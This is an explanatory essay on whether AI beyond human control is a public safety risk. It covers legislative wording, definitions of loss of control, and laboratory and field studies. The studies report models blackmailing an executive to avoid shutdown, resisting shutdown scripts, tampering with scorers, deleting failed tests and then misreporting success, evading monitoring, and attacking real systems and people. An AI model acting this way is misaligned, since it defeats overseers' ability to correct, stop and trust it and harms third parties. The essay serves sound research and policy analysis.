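# AI beyond human control as a public safety risk: the argument, its legal wording and the objections

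## The claim that uncontrolled AI endangers the public

In August 2024 the California Legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have put safety duties on the companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Section 2(c) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), one of the "findings" with which legislators explain why they are acting, states in a single sentence the concern that AI could endanger the public if people do not properly control it. Lawmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere have written the same concern into definitions, reporting duties and proposed bans. The sentence begins "If not properly subject to human controls" and warns that future development in AI could "be used to create novel threats" to the safety and security of the public. Its examples are biological, chemical and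 nuclear weapons, and weapons for cyberattack.

### Two readings of the finding

Read word by word, the sentence is mostly about misuse, meaning harm by a person who uses an AI system as a tool, rather than runaway machines. Its grammatical subject is "future development in artificial intelligence", so what may lack human controls is an activity rather than a particular AI system. In a statute, the plural "controls" usually means measures, as in export controls, and it has that sense elsewhere in the bill, in a clause on "technical or administrative controls". The passive phrase "be used to" leaves out who would use the development to create threats. The examples suggest that people would, since people build and fire the weapons and AI's part is "enabling" them to do it.

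The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, presented it in much the same way. His office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* lists the dangers as novel biological weapons, cyberattacks and risks to critical infrastructure. It cites a survey in which 73% of AI researchers had substantial or extreme concern about AI reaching dangerous groups. The state Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a staff analysis from April 2024 for the committee's hearing, likewise attributes the potential for harm to powerful models "in the hands of malicious actors".

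But the finding doesn't name who would use the dangerous capability, so it can also be read to mean the AI system itself. The first version of the bill, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), has the identical finding, and a later clause names both possible users. It would have barred a developer from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained that "an individual, or the covered model itself," could use its hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. The final bill also counted some harms by a model acting with "limited human oversight". In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) focused on this second danger. The committee's staff wrote that the bill would set up strong supervision against "loss of control of autonomous AI systems", possibly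 ending in human extinction, a description they took from an open letter by current and former employees of AI companies. Two committees of the same legislature, eleven weeks apart, therefore described the bill's purpose with different emphasis, though the senate staff also discussed existential risk and the bill changed in between.

Misuse and loss of control call for different safeguards. To prevent people from misusing a model, its developer can screen customers, train the model to refuse requests for help with weapons, watch accounts for suspicious activity and protect the model's files from theft. Most of these measures assume that the model does what its developer trained it to do. That assumption fails when control is lost, even though the users may mean no harm. Safeguards against loss of control include testing how the model behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful, restricting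 what it can access, monitoring its actions, and keeping a way to stop it that still works when needed. A model that obeyed every instruction would solve the control problem but make the misuse problem worse, because it would also obey harmful instructions.

Some safeguards protect against both misuse and loss of control. Good security around a model's files, for example, hinders both a thief and a system that is copying itself out. The two dangers can also occur together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda for safety research, includes cases where people deliberately release a highly autonomous system. Still, separating the two is now the usual practice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organizations, puts malicious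 use in one class of risk and malfunctions in another, and classifies loss of control as a malfunction.

### The argument in four premises

On the loss-of-control reading, the full argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems may act against what the people responsible for them intend.
2. Those people may fail to notice or stop it in time.
3. The result could be harm on the scale of a public disaster.
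4. Developers' own incentives and existing law do not guard against this enough.

Therefore the law should require controls.

A person can accept some of these premises and reject others. If software misbehaves while engineers are watching and they promptly switch it off, premise 1 holds but premise 2 does not. If an agent cheats on its coding work for months without anyone noticing, both hold, but premise 3 fails if only the agent's owner bears the loss. Premise 4 is about companies, courts and regulators, so no experiment on a model can settle it.

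The evidence for premise 4 is testimony and institutional record. The employees whose letter the Assembly staff quoted wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They were in a position to know, though their letter offers an opinion and no measurements. In 2025 California enacted SB 53, a successor to the vetoed bill, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In it, the Legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and noted that most risk management was still voluntary. An opponent of legislation can cite the same count as proof that companies act without a statute, so the dispute is over whether they do enough.

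Premises 1 to 3 are claims about what may happen, and possibility alone justifies very little, since almost any technology could conceivably cause a disaster. To support the conclusion, the risk must be large enough to justify the burden of the controls, which the conclusion does not specify. A duty to report accidents could be justified by a smaller risk than a ban could. Bengio and colleagues described the resulting problem as an "evidence dilemma", because early rules may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

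The other feature is that evidence for this argument can be confused with evidence for the misuse argument, which starts from a different premise (people may use AI systems to cause mass harm) and reaches much the same conclusion. Legislators often treat the two together, so evidence for one can be mistaken for evidence for the other. An experiment in which a chatbot helps a novice handle a pathogen would support the misuse argument but not premise 1, because the chatbot is doing what its user wants.

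### How models come to behave as they do

The behavior of a modern AI model comes from training, not from instructions that programmers write line by line, so Premise 1 sounds odd to anyone who thinks of all software that way. Developers begin with a very large collection of numbers, called the model weights, set at random. They run text through the model, which predicts the next word or fragment of a word. A program measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After training on trillions of words and fragments, the weights encode a great deal about language and the world it describes. Post-training then turns this predictor into a useful assistant. People or automatic graders score the model's answers, and further adjustments make high-scoring answers more likely.

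Training favors any weights that score well, but the score depends on what the grader can detect, and quite different behaviors can score well on the same examples. Suppose a model earns its reward when a computer program passes a set of tests. The model can earn it by repairing the program or by altering the tests, and if the grader does not catch the alteration, training strengthens that habit just as readily. Developers cannot simply read the finished weights to find out which habit they have produced. They try the model on sample cases, but no sample covers every situation it will meet in use.

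Some researchers argue that the risk goes far beyond cheating on tests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several of their arguments. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that, without specific countermeasures, the most straightforward way of building advanced AI is likely to end in loss of control. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and coauthors argued in 2025 that training for reward could produce agents with aims their developers never intended, and that skill at deception, programming and long-term planning would help such agents evade control. These arguments, which are based on how training works, give good grounds for thinking that training does not guarantee the intended behavior. The stronger claim that dangerous behavior is likely has to be tested by observation.

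Misbehavior of this kind matters more in an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running code or using websites, with little step-by-step instruction. A chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent can make a mistake and take many more steps, with consequences, before anyone checks.

The weights bear on premise 2 because they are a file. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, and the original developer's off switch does not work on that copy. SB 1047's shutdown requirement accounted for this limit. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that developers would have needed a shutdown capability only for models they controlled.

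Legislators also need to specify which models they mean, and several American texts do so by the amount of computation used in training. SB 1047 set the threshold at 10^26 operations, each an elementary step of arithmetic. The bill defined a large computing cluster as one with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full speed, would take between eleven and twelve days to reach the threshold. Wiener's office put the cost of such a training run at over $100 million.

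Wiener's rationale, which the Senate Judiciary Committee reproduced, was that a model's average performance rises predictably with training computation. The largest models at the time had used about 10^25 operations, and Wiener thought it prudent to test models that used more than ten times that amount for dangerous capabilities. A coalition of industry associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, replied that this threshold would be obsolete within a year and that size is a poor measure of risk, since a small malicious model can be worse than a large responsible one.

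The Assembly staff also found a weakness in how the bill treated fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data. A company that fine-tuned someone else's model became responsible for the result only after using 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the minimum for a new model. But fine-tuning starts to change a model's behavior after about 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), according to OpenAI. That is one part in 65 million of GPT-4's original training data, which leaked and possibly unreliable figures put at 13 trillion tokens. A compute threshold can identify models that deserve a closer look, but it does not measure whether anyone can control them.

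### How the concern reached lawmakers

California endorsed a version of the idea in 2018, when the Legislature adopted the Asilomar Principles as guiding values for AI policy. Researchers and others had agreed on these 23 guidelines the year before. According to the Senate Judiciary staff's summary, one of their aims is to "maintain human control over AI". The principles were aspirational, and the real change came in March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter included the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

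The best-known statement of that year is a single sentence in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), published on May 30. It reads "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though no leaders of Meta. The sentence does not mention control or specify how AI might cause extinction. A signer could have had in mind engineered pandemics or machines beyond anyone's control, and this breadth probably helped attract signers. The statement is good evidence that the heads of three leading companies publicly accepted that the stakes were that high, but it is not evidence for or against premises 1 and 2.

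In July 2023, the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* used vocabulary closer to that of ordinary regulation in its subtitle, "Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). States routinely regulate for public safety but have no established practice of regulating against extinction. The paper had 24 authors, whose affiliations included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several universities.

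On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order's official definition of a "dual-use foundation model" covers broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples of how a model could do this. Two concern weapons and cyberattacks, and the third is "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" by deception or obfuscation.

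Like the California finding, this wording does not say who or what would be acting. "Permitting" could mean that the model lets a person slip past an overseer, and the definition's next sentence does mention "users" who exploit unsafe capabilities. The more natural reading is that the model itself evades the humans who are supposed to control it. One of the order's reporting duties supports this second reading, because companies had to give the government the results of safety tests that included "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". The initial reporting threshold was 10^26 operations, a figure SB 1047 later shared. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). An order of June 2026 includes tasks similar to some of those in the revoked order, according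 to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Two days after Biden signed, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It distinguishes the two dangers more clearly than either American text, saying that substantial risks may come from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories attributed both partly to AI capabilities that nobody fully understands and that are therefore hard to predict. They promised research and cooperation but took on no binding duties.

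Three months later, Wiener introduced SB 1047, with a finding that combined what the declaration had kept separate. The Legislature changed the wording for SB 53, whose 2025 finding refers to catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. A working group that advised the state had meanwhile concluded that evidence had grown for both weapons risks and loss-of-control concerns, and Wiener's office quoted that passage in support of the new bill. SB 53 requires developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, but it does not define "loss of control".

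## What counts as losing control of an AI system

Specialists have not agreed on what "loss of control" means. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper about spotting such events from public information, quotes a policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date". The paper notes that the term, taken literally, covers a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails. Other writers reserve it for disasters from which humanity never recovers. A legal duty to report every loss of control would produce a flood of trivial reports if the term were read literally, while the narrower meaning would limit the duty to disasters that might leave no one alive to report them.

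### Who controls what, and how

A person or organization controls an AI system when they can reliably direct it to do the task they set, correct its behavior when it goes wrong, and stop it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses nearly the same three criteria.

Different people hold these abilities over the same system. Someone using a chatbot can direct it and close the window, but only the developer can retrain the model, and the cloud company that hosts it can switch off the machines. Even a developer that runs a model on its own servers may control the model but not the effects of what it has already done, such as the emails it has sent. The claim "we have lost control of the AI" is therefore incomplete without details of who has lost which ability, and over what.

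Human oversight means that people watch what a system does and can intervene. It is one way of keeping control, but people can have either without the other. A clerk who approves an AI system's decisions faster than anyone could read them formally oversees the system but has very little control over it. According to the UK's House of Lords Library, this might happen because the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to follow, or because people trust automated decisions too much (automation bias). Conversely, an automatic cutoff can stop a system while nobody is watching. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends such "circuit breakers" and compares them to trading halts on stock markets and emergency shutdowns in nuclear plants.

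Predictability is also different from control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that humanity can predict the sunrise but does not control it. Conversely, the owner of a chess program can't guess its next move but can close the program at any time. Unpredictability still makes control harder, because people who don't see a failure coming have less time to stop it.

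Misalignment, where a system behaves in ways its developers or users did not intend, is a common cause of losing control, but it isn't the same thing. Bengio and colleagues describe an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". Nobody intended that message, but the developer could still change or withdraw the chatbot. Control can also be lost without misalignment. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes a scenario in which an AI system understands its designers' aims better than its human controller does, sees that an order would create a hazard, and does not carry it out. The system is aligned with its designers' aims and may even be right, but the controller can no longer rely on it to obey.

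### Four expert definitions

Most expert definitions of losing control require much more than an AI system disobeying a single order. Two of the four compared here come from large international reviews. The others come from a 2025 report on emergency preparedness by Somani and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, and a statement that scientists signed in Shanghai the same year. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes the signers as leading Chinese and international scientists. They also called for red lines and research on AI that is safe by design. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, quote the RAND and Shanghai definitions in a survey of the field.

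| Definition | Can people regain control? | How capable is the system? | Must there be harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bengio and colleagues (International AI Safety Report 2026) | Only at extreme cost, or not at all | General-purpose | No |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | "No clear path" | "Advanced" | No |
| RAND, 2025 | Not specified | Autonomous and general-purpose | Yes: unintended and "potentially catastrophic" consequences |
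| Shanghai statement, 2025 | Not specified | General-purpose | No, but there must be catastrophic and existential risk |

The two reviews used to agree on recovery, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left open whether loss of control includes cases where recovery is possible but very difficult and expensive. The 2026 wording includes them. This matters when people know how to regain control but are reluctant to do it because of the cost, as they might be if the only remedy were to shut down every data center on a continent.

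Gruetzemacher based a planning scheme on the new wording. If recovery would be extremely costly, governments need plans to contain the system and then remove it. If recovery would be impossible, no response plan helps, so the work has to be done before control is lost. One of Gruetzemacher's examples is fitting energy infrastructure with physical shutoffs that only people can operate, which could make recovery possible, though still extremely costly.

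None of the four definitions requires superintelligence, though Stix and colleagues found other writers who do require it. The 2025 Singapore text gave "AGI", meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people, as its example of an advanced system, but the 2026 edition dropped that example. In practice, a system would need to be more capable than the wording suggests. Bengio and colleagues explain that it would need to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and block people's countermeasures.

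Only RAND's definition includes actual harm. Under the 2026 international definition, an AI system that had copied itself onto millions of computers and then sat idle would qualify if removing it were costly enough. The international definition seems better for testing the public safety argument, whose third premise is that a loss of control would lead to disaster. A definition that includes the disaster makes that premise true by definition.

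### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues treated loss of control as a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no question. They rated scenarios by severity (how many people are affected, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Interrupting the harm means both preventing further unintended actions by the AI system and halting the harmful process it has already started.

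- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. One of their examples is a coding agent that deleted a company's database after being told to change nothing. Another is OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. In one scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.
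- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent, as in human extinction.

In their view, only the bounded and strict categories count as loss of control. Deviation does not count, although they allow that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

To decide where to draw the lines, the study searched 130 works for detailed explanations of how an AI system could bring about some outcome. Forty of these scenarios fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. The study kept the 12 whose outcomes were concrete enough for a cost estimate. For half of the 12, it found an existing estimate for the same or a very similar disaster, and for the rest it made its own rough calculations.

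They then converted each cost into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1 scores 0 and the maximum, $550 trillion, scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds just under 7 points. Stix and colleagues put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, or 62 points. They based it on a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation. The least costly of the 12 scenarios cost $30 billion, or about 71 points. Eight scenarios counted as bounded loss of control, including two engineered pandemics and a large war. The other four, all of which involved human extinction, counted as strict loss of control.

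Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both axes of the graph, severity and persistence, which they considered nearly equivalent for these scenarios. Every point therefore lies on the diagonal, and the method can't distinguish a ruinous market crash that ends in ten minutes from slower damage that costs the same and takes years to stop. Persistence, as they define it, also doesn't quite measure control. If an AI system helped to release a pathogen, people might switch the system off the same afternoon, but the pandemic would continue.

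The paper included only scenarios whose cost could be estimated. This favored extinction, which it concedes is unusually easy to price, and ruled out the gradual disempowerment of humanity, which it considered too uncertain. The paper takes the absence of any scenario below $1.4 billion as a sign that the term does not cover small events. That absence is fair evidence of how people who write such scenarios use the term, but weak evidence of where the danger begins, because few people would write a scenario about a deleted database. The threshold could also be lower. The same US assessment used $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. That figure would not reclassify any of the 12 scenarios, but a real incident costing $500 million would no longer count as a deviation.

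### Control as reaching goals, and control as staying within limits

Chin and colleagues complain that writers on loss of control rarely say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. A person, a company or a whole society can be in control if it can set and revise its goals and has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It must also have a wide enough range of responses to cope with obstacles, which cyberneticians call requisite variety, and the aims of its parts must fit the aims of the whole.

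On this account, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. Courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, for example, can't reliably reach sound verdicts, even though every AI tool involved may be doing exactly what its user asked. Whether control has been lost also depends on the level considered. Air Canada lost control of some discounts, but not of the whole airline, when its chatbot issued them against company policy.

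The drawback of this account is its breadth. Chin and colleagues accept that losses of control in their sense have "existed for a long time" and do not require anything near superintelligence. They also leave it to context what counts as "plausible" or "reliable". A statute using their definition would cover many problems that no AI developer could fix. Still, they are right that an off switch is only a means to an end, since a city that switched off the AI system running its waterworks could lose its water supply.

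Barrett and colleagues start from accident prevention, using a method called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) and its technique for finding hazards, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which engineers developed for safety-critical industries. A controller, here a human, sends commands to a process that includes an AI system, receives information back through sensors, and has a mental picture of how the process works. The system is safe while it stays within set limits, called safety constraints, and when it leaves them, control has failed.

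A controller can get a command wrong in four ways: failing to give it when it is needed, giving it when it is not, giving it at the wrong time, or keeping it in force for the wrong length of time. Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to be especially troublesome with AI, because the system may act much faster than the people in charge of it. The method also catches failures in which nothing is broken. For example, a model may behave well in tests because it recognizes them as tests. The stop button works, but nobody presses it because the people in charge misunderstand the model. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay by a former risk modeler at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, makes the same general point, that safety is a property of the whole system.

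Barrett and colleagues tried their framework on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in chat messages, and found it straightforward to apply. The test was limited to a simple loop with a human controller during everyday operation. It left out groups of interacting agents, systems that improve themselves and the regulators above the controller. The researchers say it is an open question whether the method would work for AI at or above human level.

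### Losing control through dependence

Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people in charge, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control. Their chapter on loss of control covers the active kind and leaves over-reliance mostly to a chapter on human autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both, as well as AI systems gradually gaining economic, cultural and governmental influence. Official thinking in China may also be moving towards a broader definition. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, an essay in the Communist Party's top theory journal seems to extend human control to include preserving human judgment and power.

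An organization would first hand a task to an AI system because the system is cheaper or better at it. The staff who used to do the task would leave or fall out of practice, and other organizations would adjust to the new speed and cost. Switching the system off would then mean losing the service. Barrett and colleagues describe controllers who know they should take a system offline but will not, because of lost revenue, disruption to critical services, pressure from investors or concern for their own reputations. Years without accidents would add to the risk if people took them as proof that the safeguards were unnecessary.

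Some evidence supports the early steps. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumors without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These results show individuals losing skill and vigilance, but the larger claim, that a whole society could become unable to take its decisions back, rests on argument. In the best-known version, from 2025, Jan Kulveit and coauthors argue that the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from what people want as AI systems replace human participants. This claim is also hard to check in time because, as Stix and colleagues note, it may be difficult to identify when control was lost.

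### Four test cases

**A program with a bug.** A company's billing software charges some customers twice. Programmers can stop the program and repair it, so no expert definition in the table applies. Chin and colleagues could say that the company briefly lost control of its billing, and under STAMP the software violated its safety constraints if those included charging correctly. Such broad definitions are useful to an engineer who wants to know why no alarm went off, but they would be useless in a law meant to single out dangerous AI because they cover most software ever written.

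**Stolen weights.** If a thief copies an obedient model and runs it, the owner can no longer direct, correct or stop that copy. The thief still can, so the copy is not outside "anyone's control" and the international definition does not apply. According to Stix and colleagues, however, military documents use "loss of control" when an adversary gains control of a weapon, and nuclear regulators use it when radioactive material goes missing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) focuses on whether the human operator can still prevent "undesired outcomes" once a model has diverged from its authorized constraints. The owner of a stolen model can't prevent them, but the model may not have diverged from its constraints. It is clearest to call the theft a loss of the owner's control and to treat the thief's use of the model as misuse. If the thief then releases the model as an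 autonomous agent that nobody can recall, that is also a loss of control in the stronger sense.

**An agent that exceeds its permissions.** A company asks an AI agent to tidy up a database. The agent finds an administrator's password and uses it to enter the payroll system, and engineers shut it down within the hour. They failed to direct the agent but regained control easily, so the international and Singapore definitions exclude the case. Apollo would call it a deviation unless the damage passed $1.4 billion. RAND's definition is harder to apply, because oversight did fail to constrain the agent for an hour, and the answer depends on what the agent could have done in that time. Under the STAMP account, the case would be a failure of control, and the next step would be to find out why stopping the agent took an hour. The company had a reliable way to stop it if an alarm worked as designed,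 but not if an engineer just happened to notice the problem.

**A society that can no longer do without its AI systems.** Hospitals, banks and ministries run on AI that follows instructions, and people would die if it were switched off. Gruetzemacher classes such overdependence as an accidental loss of control, and the Singapore definition covers it if people have passively ceded control. Apollo's method doesn't cover it. But dependence alone can't amount to loss of control, because modern societies also depend on electricity, and few people would say that they have lost control of the power grid. Engineers can still shut down one power station at a time, and governments can replace old stations with a different kind. The society in this case has kept control if it can likewise retrain or replace its AI systems one by one and change what they are for. It has lost control if nobody understands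 the systems well enough to correct them, or if no institution can decide that they should change.

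## Whether AI systems disobey and whether people would notice

Laboratory tests are directly relevant to the argument's first two premises, that AI systems may disobey and that people may not notice or stop them in time. In 2025 the best-known tests used fictional scenarios that gave a model a reason to disobey. By 2026 researchers were also counting how often agents break rules during ordinary tasks, which provides better evidence, though the results are less dramatic.

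### The experiments of 2025

The most famous of the stories came from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested 16 models from several developers by giving each a job handling email at an invented company. Each model had a goal and could send messages without approval. It could learn from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Nobody asked the model to do anything about either fact. In the version where the company's new direction also conflicted with the model's goal, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive over the affair in 96% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.

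The researchers had deliberately closed off the acceptable ways for the model to reach its goal, so these rates don't predict how often an office assistant will turn to blackmail. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use. In a companion scenario about leaking company documents, the researchers removed both the conflict over goals and the threat of replacement, and the leaking almost disappeared, so something in the situation was triggering it. Direct instructions against such conduct reduced the blackmail but did not end it.

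Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit, ran a simpler test the same year. The philosopher David Thorstad describes it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a critique of this kind of evidence. The researchers had 13 models work through a list of math problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next use of the command would start a script to shut it down. A model that still managed to answer further problems counted as resisting. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

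The models' resistance to shutdown is less surprising given that they were told to finish the problems and nothing in their instructions gave the shutdown priority. The researchers then added an instruction to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the researchers specified that the instruction applied even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4's rate was still 67%. It fell to 2% only when they gave the instruction priority over "literally any other instruction".

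Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind ran follow-up tests on three leading models. The models stopped resisting shutdown entirely when told that they could shut themselves down by continuing to fetch problems. They also stopped entirely when told that the operators were shutting the model down to wipe it and replace it with a more capable one. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after learning this, so confusion over conflicting orders explains the results better than self-preservation does.

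Thorstad adds that Palisade used a single task, that nothing harmful depended on the outcome, and that one of the 13 models accounted for most of the resistance to shutdown. In Thorstad's view, a model ignoring a shutdown to finish mathematics problems is weak evidence of how a model would behave if its actions would lead to a catastrophe. The goals of a model in that position might include human welfare, for example, and a catastrophe would defeat them. This is a good objection to using the tests as evidence of existential risk. It is a weaker objection to premise 1, which requires only a system that acts against what its operators intend. Whatever the cause, Grok 4 ignored a plain instruction in about two thirds of runs.

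### How often newer models break the rules

The broadest current comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026. Its "reward hacking" benchmark, which Gray Swan files under loss of control, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, agents had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

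Across 20 models, the share of runs with cheating went from 0.8% to 62.8%. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
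| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Faisal gives Claude Opus 5.5, for example, a confidence interval (the range of true rates that fit the data) of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also has a possible conflict of interest because it sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on such conflicts. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too wide for either the uncertainty or the possible conflict of interest to explain.

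The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every model it tested. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers exercises in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system, within set rules. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. The five models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its attempts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often than weaker ones, and AISI concluded that the behavior depends on the details of training rather than on capability alone.

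AISI had accidentally misconfigured one of these exercises, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a way to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI thought it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Clear orders not to cheat help a great deal, as clear orders did in the shutdown tests, but they don't work on every model. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks with three versions of the instructions, and audited all 1,518 resulting records. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant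 automatic failure. Even then, eight models produced successes by cheating, and for four models a stricter prompt led to more cheating.

Selena Zhang and the Docent team at the research organization Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used coding agents, none of them set up to tempt a model (Zhang 2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*). An agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of the sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. Some agents merged code changes into a project's main version without authorization or claimed an approval they had not received. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. The sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own work, so these rates may not hold for coding in general.

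Agents have also harmed outsiders during testing. In August 2026, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents in one of its hacking evaluations had taken "sustained action against real people beyond the remit of their task". The agents came from OpenAI and Anthropic and tried to trick a person into running malicious code, according to Stanciuc's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into the Hugging Face platform during an evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined that incident.

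### What a cheat shows about control

When an agent cheats by going outside the limits set for its task, this shows that people failed to direct it, but not that they were unable to correct or stop it. Premise 1 requires only that failure, not a hostile motive. AISI's use of the word "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive. The US standards agency NIST attributes cheating to training on tasks where exploiting loopholes earns a high reward.

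Gray Swan's results suggest that developers can reduce cheating, since Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for Claude Opus 5. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of that improvement could be because newer models are better at recognizing tests, which would make it less reassuring.

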